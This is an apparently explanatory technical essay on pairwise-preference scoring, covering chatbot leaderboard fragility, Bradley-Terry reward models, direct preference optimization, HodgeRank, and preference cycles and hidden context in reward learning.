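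A review of 101 data sets suggests that about ten comparisons per essay are usually enough for a reliable scale. Chatbot leaderboards have far more comparisons per model, but people also use them to distinguish models that are nearly equal.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. This method can miss smaller sets that would also change the order, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers they found.

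Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Upsets like these have the most influence because the fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. Removing a loss to an equal opponent lowers a model's expected wins by 0.5, while removing a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time lowers them by 0.95.

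| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
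| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Close scores at the top seem to explain fragile rankings better than bad votes do. Basketball results don't depend on careless voters, yet the NBA ranking was more fragile than most of the chatbot rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings are generally harder to change when the score gaps are larger.

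Removing votes at random had much less effect. The leader on Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when the researchers dropped 1% of the votes, and in 97 of 100 when they dropped 0.1%. The leaders of the other rankings stayed first in every trial at 1%.

We can use these two survival rates to estimate how close the top two models were. Dropping a random 1% of the data typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, and dropping 0.1% moves it by about a thirtieth. Both rates fit a gap of roughly 0.07 standard errors. If we had no prior reason to favor either model, the probability that the leader was really better would be about 53%.

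The data had never shown which of the two models was better, as an ordinary confidence interval would have made clear, so the two votes didn't overturn a well-supported result. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that put one model below another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. Under that rule, removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. That is still a tiny share of the votes, but some model will probably be close to any cutoff.

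The finding matters most for people who look only at the ranking. According to MIT News, someone who picks the top model likely expects it to beat the others on their own, similar tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate the models, and checking the quality of votes. Collecting more votes of the same kind would be slow. If the true gap were as small as the measured one, it would take about 800 times as many votes, or some 47 million, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

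## From a table of scores to a neural reward model, 2017 to 2026

A leaderboard can keep collecting votes on the same few models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that each model on Chatbot Arena had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In the training data for a reward model, N responses usually come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged.

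Sports analysts have a similar problem with a team that has no results yet. One solution, which Springall published in 1973, is to make each item's score a weighted sum of its known features and fit the weights. For the bread responses, weights of 1.39 for being correct and −0.69 for rambling give A, B and C their usual scores. They also give −0.69 to a response that is both wrong and rambling, although no judge has seen one.

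A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a network that reads the text. The usual design takes a language model and replaces its layer for predicting the next word with one that outputs the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the score comes from the last token (a word or part of a word) of the response, and that developers discard the outputs at all earlier tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this as the standard design, with sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

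### The loss and its gradient

The fitting principle is still maximum likelihood. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where σ is the logistic function. Minimizing the total loss over all comparisons is the same as maximizing the log-likelihood. If d is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.13 when d is 2, and 2.13 when d is −2.

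Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each step, is

−(1 − σ(d)) × ∇(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The first factor sets how strongly the pair affects the weights, and the second describes how the score gap responds to a change in the weights. The first factor is 0.88 for a pair that the network ranks wrongly by 2 and 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by 2, so it is about seven times as large for the wrongly ranked pair.

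This is Elo's rule again, since 1 − σ(d) is the result minus the predicted probability. But an Elo update changes only the two players' ratings, while a step in the network's weights also changes the scores of responses that weren't in the comparison, which is how the network can learn to score new text.

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected scores grows, but it never reaches zero. If each response appears in only one comparison, the best score gap for every pair is infinite, and a network that can memorize its training pairs can always reduce the loss by scaling up its scores. In practice, short training runs and penalties on large weights keep the scores finite.

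### Clips, summaries and instructions

Christiano and colleagues used this loss in 2017 for short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their network gave a reward to each moment of a clip, and they applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2))

where R_1 and R_2 are the sums of the rewards in each clip. Judges therefore compared whole clips, but the network learned rewards for single moments. If a judge called two clips equally good, each got half a win.

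Their assumption that judges answer at random 10% of the time also weakens the training signal from pairs where the network strongly disagrees with the judge. Suppose the network scores the rejected option 6 points above the preferred one. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of almost 1, the largest possible. With the 10% assumption, the magnitude is only 0.04, because the judge probably made a mistake. If the gap is 2 points, it is still 0.60.

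With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy moved on to behavior that those comparisons didn't cover. As a result, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

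Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved from clips to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and built their reward model from a language model they had already trained to write summaries. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

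Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8%. The largest policy's reward model also worked fairly well on news articles, which weren't in its training data. It matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But it was biased toward long summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

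Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data.

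These 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate comparisons, because a ranking of nine responses has only 362,880 possible orders, while 36 independent comparisons have about 69 billion possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the network had to score each response only once. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with more responses from dominating the training.

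The reward model had 6 billion parameters and trained on 33,000 prompts. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a reward model could be more accurate than that. If two labelers each independently pick the favored response 84% of the time, they agree about 73% of the time, while a reward model that always ranks the favored response first matches their choices 84% of the time. The limit on accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%, depending on how much the noise varies from pair to pair.

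### Direct preference optimization

Stiennon and Ouyang both trained their policies to earn high reward without moving too far from the language model they started with. A policy optimized too hard against a learned reward eventually gets worse, so they subtracted a penalty:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π_ref is the starting model, the policy π that maximizes this quantity is

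π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three bread responses. With β = 1, the best policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which is Luce's choice rule. With β = 0.5, they become 76%, 19% and 5%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around to get the reward from the policy:

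r(x, y) = β log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which would take far too long to compute. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels out of the score gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log σ( β log[π(y_c given x)/π_ref(y_c given x)] − β log[π(y_r given x)/π_ref(y_r given x)] )

Developers can minimize this loss directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the starting model's. The gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it again gives more weight to pairs that the scores rank in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate.

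"Direct Preference Optimization" also proved that, under mild assumptions, rewards written in this form can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt give the same preferences and the same best policy, and one function in every such family has the required form. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

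A small β turns mild preferences into large changes in behavior. With β = 0.1, a 2-to-1 preference for A over B multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 2^10, or 1,024. If A wins every comparison with B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the policy should never write B, whatever the value of β. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues, who found that direct preference optimization can overfit badly when preferences are deterministic. This is a serious concern when most pairs are compared only once, because a single comparison always makes the preference look deterministic.

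### Margins, centering and graded labels

Developers have added several terms to the basic loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a required margin between the two scores, reward centering, a length penalty, and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

**Margins.** A margin m changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), so the chosen response has to outscore the rejected one by m before the size of the loss's gradient with respect to d falls to one half. Touvron and colleagues used margins in this way when developing Meta's Llama 2. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that the margin should vary from pair to pair, because some chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones and others only slightly better, as in role-playing dialogues.

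Margins also change what the scores mean. Fitting bread responses A and B with a margin of 1 raises the score gap from 0.69 to 1.20. With the larger gap, the usual formula gives A a 77% chance of winning, rather than 67%.

**Centering.** After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with human-written demonstrations. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, it preserves any differences in average score between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had centered the scores separately for each prompt to make the rewards less variable.

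**Graded labels.** The developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference. They merged "significantly better" with "better" and dropped the comparisons with weaker grades, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use the loss

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d)

where d is now the first response's score minus the second's. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and "same" 0.5. The pull on a pair is Z − σ(d), so a "slightly better" label stops pulling when the gap reaches 1.10 and no longer asks for an infinite one.

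Liu and colleagues assume that the labels for a pair average out to the share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 80%, yes-or-no labels would be 1 for 80% of judges and 0 for the rest. With "same" as a third option, 60% of judges could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The second set of labels has a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.16, so one comparison gives as much information about the average as about 2.7 yes-or-no comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage, and in their experiments finer labels gave more accurate reward models. Including some ties also helped, even with the same total number of comparisons.

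But the assumption fails if judges report their own preferences. Suppose 75% of judges call A slightly better and 25% call B slightly better. Yes-or-no labels would average the correct 0.75. The graded labels would average 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.63, because averaging them counts the disagreement twice. The fitted gap would be 0.51 instead of 1.10. Liu and colleagues suggest telling judges that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that response. This would solve the problem if judges can estimate such shares, but that seems harder than saying which response they like.

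*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over scores, much like Thurstone's varying impressions. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach.

### Pairs that look alike

Two pairs can be equally wrong and still affect the network very differently. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, traced this to the second factor in the gradient. Let h_c and h_r be the lists of numbers that represent the two responses just before the final layer. The size of the gradient for that layer is exactly

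(1 − σ(d)) × (distance between h_c and h_r)

For the rest of the network, a similar product gives an upper limit on the gradient, under a smoothness assumption. Suppose the network scores the rejected response 2 points above the preferred one in a pair whose responses are a distance of 1 apart. In a second pair, it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, and the responses are 10 apart. The final layer gets a gradient of 0.88 from the first pair and 1.19 from the second, so the pair that the network already ranks correctly has more effect.

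Xie and colleagues checked this on RewardBench, a set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with the distance. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. This makes sense because a correct piece of code and a copy with one fatal mistake look almost identical, while a refusal looks very different from an answer to a harmful request.

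Their fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent training and divides it by the pair's own distance. They trained two small reward models on 80,000 comparisons with this loss and several others:

| Loss | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.25% | 74.70% |
| With a margin inside the logistic function | 71.23% | 74.15% |
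| With the margin as a weight on the loss | 72.53% | 74.84% |
| With softened labels | 69.95% | 74.39% |
| NormBT | 73.57% | 76.96% |

The figures are average accuracy on RewardBench. Xie and colleagues report 75.24% for the ordinary loss on Llama, but their results for the four categories average 74.70%, so one of those numbers must be a misprint. With either figure, margins made little difference or lowered accuracy. A centering term that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero left Gemma's average unchanged at 72.23%.

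NormBT's advantage came mostly from reasoning, where it raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points across two training sets and both models. On three harder benchmarks, it raised Gemma's average by 0.5 to 4 points. These are useful gains for such a simple change, but they depend on the running average. When the researchers used each pair's distance without it, accuracy fell to 67.78%, well below the accuracy with the ordinary loss.

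If the Bradley-Terry model holds, data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough, giving some pairs more weight doesn't change the best scores, so "bias" may be too strong a word for the effect. With limited training, though, the weights affect which pairs the network learns to rank correctly.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues asked why the Bradley-Terry loss should work at all with so few comparisons per response, and whether reward models need it. They start with a proof that a neural network trained with this loss converges to the true rewards, up to an additive constant. They assume that the true reward changes smoothly with a fixed numerical representation of the text, that few pairs have probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks with the number of comparisons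 n roughly as

n^(−a/(a + d))

Here d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and a is larger when the reward is smoother and extreme probabilities are rarer. With a = 4 and two dimensions, eight times as many comparisons cut the error to a quarter. But language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, and with the same a and 2,000 dimensions, halving the error would take about 2 to the power of 500 times as many comparisons. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and real rewards may depend on far fewer dimensions. So the proof shows that the method is sound in principle but doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice.

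Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. If so, any increasing transformation of the true reward will do, and developers can use any method that predicts the order well. They point out that Bradley-Terry also estimates preference probabilities, which may be a harder problem than the task requires.

They prove that if a model agrees closely enough with noisy judges, it will also usually agree with the true order. The proof requires the model to match more than 85% of the judges' answers, but Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched about 72%, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

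The proposed alternative is an ordinary classifier. It is trained on each response separately, with a label of 1 if the response won its comparison and 0 if it lost. The predicted log-odds of winning are used as the reward. In the bread example, A won 44 of its 60 comparisons, B won 30 and C won 16, which gives scores of 1.01, 0 and −1.01. The order is the same as with Bradley-Terry, but the gaps are 1.01 instead of 0.69. The classifier ignores which response each one was compared with, so it could underrate a response that was compared only with strong ones.

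Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the language model (six versions), the data set (two), the way of sampling responses, the number of comparisons (5,000 to 40,000) and the error rate of the judges (5% to 38%). They used an existing reward model with added noise in place of human judges. To test each new reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 responses, then scored its choice with the existing reward model.

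The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry across all the amounts of data, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data probably have more errors than that, which would favor the classifiers, since a 73% agreement rate between labelers implies an error rate of at least 16%.

The result is surprising because the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a wrong model of the judges can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. The classifier may handle noise better when data are limited. It's unclear whether the result carries over to full-sized reward models, because these runs trained only small models on top of fixed representations of the text. The test was to pick the best of 500 responses, so it didn't measure whether the gaps between scores were accurate.

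The runs also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which gave better reward models than the usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar. Sun and colleagues explain that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so judges make fewer mistakes. In one of their calculations, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

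Comparing answers to different prompts may not work as well with people as with a simulated judge. A reward model can score an answer about bread and an answer about tax law on the same scale, but a person may have no idea which is better. If the simulated judge was trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward models are, its training also gave it little basis for comparing answers across prompts.

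The use that Sun and colleagues tested needs only the correct order of rewards, but order is not enough when rewards are added up, as Christiano and colleagues did within each clip. Suppose one clip has rewards of 2 and 2 and another has 3 and 0, so the first has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring every reward keeps the individual rewards in the same order, but the second clip now has the higher total, 9 to 8. Christiano and colleagues found that the relative sizes of rewards mattered for learning in their robot tasks.

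The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter when a policy trains against a penalty for moving away from its starting model. With β = 1, tripling the bread scores would make the best policy write A 88% of the time instead of 57%. Tripling β as well would undo this, but no choice of β can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others.

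## When no single score fits, 2011 to 2026

Noise and missing data make scores uncertain, and more comparisons can fix both. But some preferences don't match any set of scores, and then more comparisons only make the wrong scores more precise.

### Adding up the log-odds around a loop

There is an exact test. Start at any item, follow a loop of comparisons back to it, and add up the log-odds of each item over the next. If a set of scores fits, each of these log-odds is a score gap, and the gaps cancel:

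(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*: a single set of scores fits all the comparisons if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, the comparisons connect all the items, and no probability is 0 or 1. One item gets a score of zero, and every other item's score is the sum of the log-odds along any path from the first item to it. Every path gives the same score because following one path out and another back makes a loop, which adds up to zero.

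For three items, this is Good's rule that odds multiply. Hamilton and colleagues note that other researchers call it an "arbitrage free" condition, after currency trading. If exchanging dollars for yen, yen for euros and euros for dollars always returns the original sum, we can give each currency a single value. Otherwise, a trader could profit by making the exchanges in that order or the reverse.

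In the bread example, the log-odds are 0.69 for A over B, 0.69 for B over C and −1.39 for C over A, which sum to zero. If the judge had picked A over C 29 times in 30, the sum would have been −1.98. That judge's preferences would still be transitive, so failing the test doesn't mean a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Even judges who perfectly follow Thurstone's Case V fail the test slightly, because Case V uses the normal curve rather than the logistic.

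With real data, noise will keep the sum from being exactly zero even when one set of scores fits. The four teams that played 22 games form a single loop, A to B to C to D and back to A. Their log-odds are −0.41, 0.51, −1.10 and 1.39, which sum to 0.39. The standard error of the sum is about 2, so these results give no reason to doubt that one set of scores fits.

### HodgeRank

A large comparison graph contains far too many loops to check one by one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, which a journal published in 2011, measure the total misfit instead. Their method, HodgeRank, can start from the observed log-odds ℓ_ij and find the scores that minimize

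Σ n_ij (r_i − r_j − ℓ_ij)²

where n_ij is again the number of comparisons between i and j. This splits the log-odds for each pair into a score gap and a remainder. The remainder is purely cyclic, in the sense that it favors no item overall. If it makes an item look stronger against some opponents, it makes the item look weaker against others by the same weighted amount. The two parts are also at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The cyclic share of the total therefore tells us how much of the data the scores leave unexplained.

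The remainder splits into inconsistencies within triangles, called the curl, and inconsistencies around longer loops that contain no triangles, called the harmonic part. The tournament of four teams has no triangles, so any inconsistency in it is harmonic. If every pair has met, we can cut any longer loop into triangles, so the harmonic part is zero.

Jiang and colleagues suggest using the split to judge which parts of a ranking to trust. Gourmets' collective preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all gourmets might prefer the second group to the first. The curl would then be large and the harmonic part small, and the ranking would be reliable between the groups but not within them.

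They tried the method on six movies from Netflix, comparing ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. When they measured the preference between two movies as the share of customers who rated the first higher minus the share who rated the second higher, the cyclic part was 30% of the total. When they used the average difference in stars instead, it was 77%. These figures may not be reliable, because a third version gave 115%, and the remainder from a least-squares fit can't exceed the total if both use the same weights. More usefully, the worst inconsistencies all involved the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, which also changed places depending on the method.

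Jiang and colleagues don't assume the cyclic part is noise. If it is large, they see no reason to think we learn more about the data from the ranking than from the cycles.

### What the fit makes of a cycle

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.54. With 100 comparisons per pair, the three items have equal win totals, so they all get the same score.

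Now suppose judges compare C with A only ten times and C wins seven. A has 73 wins from 110 comparisons, B has 100 from 200, and C has 37 from 110. The fit now ranks them A, B, C.

| Preference | Observed | Fit with 100, 100 and 100 comparisons | Fit with 100, 100 and 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 22% |

C won 70% of its contests with A, but the second fit gives A a 78% chance of winning. HodgeRank gives almost the same numbers and makes it easier to see why. The three remainders must add up to 2.54, and the best fit makes each one inversely proportional to its pair's number of comparisons, so the pair with ten comparisons takes ten twelfths of the total.

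The ranking therefore depends on which pair the researchers compared least. If they had compared A with B only ten times, the order would have been B, C, A. Comparing one pair less often also makes the data look more consistent. The cyclic share is 100% when all pairs have equal counts but 36% when one pair has only ten comparisons, although the judges' preferences are the same.

Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a projection, like the shadow of a solid object on a flat surface. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average, over the pairs in the data, of

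p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the true probability for a pair and q is the fitted one. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. In the example, it is 0.005 for each of the well-covered pairs and 0.52 for the neglected one. Multiplying by the number of comparisons and adding gives a total of 6.2. Equal scores would give 17.3, so the fit accepts one very bad prediction in exchange for two fairly good ones.

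To test the theory, they took probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no scores would fit exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. Then they trained small networks on samples from both the original and altered probabilities.

| Comparisons | Error in scores, model holds | Error in scores, model broken | Error in probabilities, model holds | Error in probabilities, model broken |
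|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same targets in both cases, but the probabilities stayed much further from the truth when the model's assumptions did not hold. A developer who saw only that the scores were settling could not tell the two cases apart.

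Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which a single score is sure to fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution and the rejected response comes independently from another. The odds of y over y′ are then

[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(y′) / p₋(y′)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a response appearing as the chosen one and as the rejected one. Each response contributes its own ratio, so the logarithm of that ratio is its score. Developers who build training pairs from a good source and a bad source can satisfy this condition by design. They break it if they make each chosen response by editing the rejected one. A score might still fit in that case, but nothing guarantees it.

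### Consistent judges who disagree

A score can also fail when every judge is consistent. Suppose 55% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other two, and everyone prefers B to C, so there is no cycle. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first and gives it a 63% chance of beating A.

B comes first because it has the most wins. It wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 72.5%. A averages 55% and C averages 22.5%. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

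Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply this result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is, which instructions the judge received, or the day of the week. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the fit orders responses by Borda count whatever the hidden context. This can fail when pairs aren't chosen uniformly. In the cycle with 100, 100 and 10 comparisons, all three items have a Borda count of 50%, but the fit still ranks them.

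The Borda count may be right to choose B as a compromise, because every judge ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. But its choice between A and B depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, would put A first with or without C. However, as Jiang and colleagues point out, finding this ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all long lists.

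People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 72.5% to 45% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a reward model in this way. They would need to know roughly what other annotators prefer, so this seems more of a risk with organized groups than with individuals.

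Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units each, then mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user. But users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

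More comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. A method can do so if the context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but a grant that matters enormously to a few people breaks that condition. Ratings of how much each person gains would solve the problem in principle, but they would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers say could be dangerous.

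They propose detecting the disagreement by giving each response a distribution of scores. One version gives each response a mean and a spread, and predicts choices using Thurstone's full equation without the correlation term. Another gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then used the reward models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in this table is the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

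| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

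The distributions did reveal the conflict. In the version with a mean and spread, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Using the distributions alone made jailbreaks slightly more of a problem. The improvement came from the cautious versions, which score each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution and so penalize responses that judges disagree about. This is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but it could make the Pell Grant case worse, because information that most users dislike and a few need would also get a low score.

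### Differences that judges miss

Xing gives another reason why a score may not fit: judges pay more attention to some differences than to others. In his model, the log-odds for a pair are

ℓ = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a judge would see after careful study, β is how much of it gets through, and η is a bias, such as a preference for the first option or a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and there is no bias, the fitted scores are just the true ones multiplied by β. If β varies, the sum around a loop usually isn't zero.

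Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is obvious (β = 2), but the differences between A and B (β = 0.4) and between A and C (β = 0.2) are hard to see. Judges will prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but B has more wins in total than A, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first. This might happen if A is better mainly because it avoids a subtle error, while C has a mistake that is obvious only next to B.

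An even split between two responses can therefore mean that they are equally good or that the judges missed the difference between them. We can't tell which from the choices alone, because a gap of 1 with a β of 0.4 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 4 with a β of 0.1. When β is small, halving it means we need about four times as many comparisons to find out which response is better, and when β is zero, no number of comparisons is enough.

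Some biases pass the loop test. If judges consistently favor long responses, each response gets a bonus for its length, and the bonuses cancel around every loop just as scores do. Passing the test shows that a single score can describe the choices, but that score may still partly measure length.

Response times might help separate close calls from missed differences. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task where the true differences were known. Each person's choices followed a logistic curve, but the steepest curve was six times as steep as the shallowest. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This is a visual task with a right answer, so it's unclear how well the method would work for comparing two essays, where reading speed and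 length would also affect the time.

### How large is the misfit?

Lasting cycles were uncommon in the experiments that followed Tversky's, but those experiments don't show how badly a single score fits people's comparisons of chatbots. Xing measured this on the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues used. He excluded ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

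The cyclic share was 4.2%. To see how much of this could be noise, Xing simulated votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. So a single set of scores doesn't fit these votes exactly, but it comes close. After correcting for noise, he estimates that using scores loses 0.0013 bits per comparison. For evenly matched chatbots, that is an error of about two percentage points in the predicted probability.

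Even this small misfit depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half-wins, noise alone would produce a misfit that large about 6% of the time. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as might be expected if code takes more effort to judge, but it wasn't statistically significant there. Xing also notes that combining different voters and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapses of attention. And the platform chose which chatbots to compare, which can hide a cycle if it rarely compares one of the pairs.

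These votes compare whole chatbots, averaged over many prompts. We know much less about responses to a single prompt. When each response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph has no loops to sum around, so the test can't detect a misfit. Most preference data for reward models has this structure and can't show whether a single score fits.

### Scores fitted to language models' own choices

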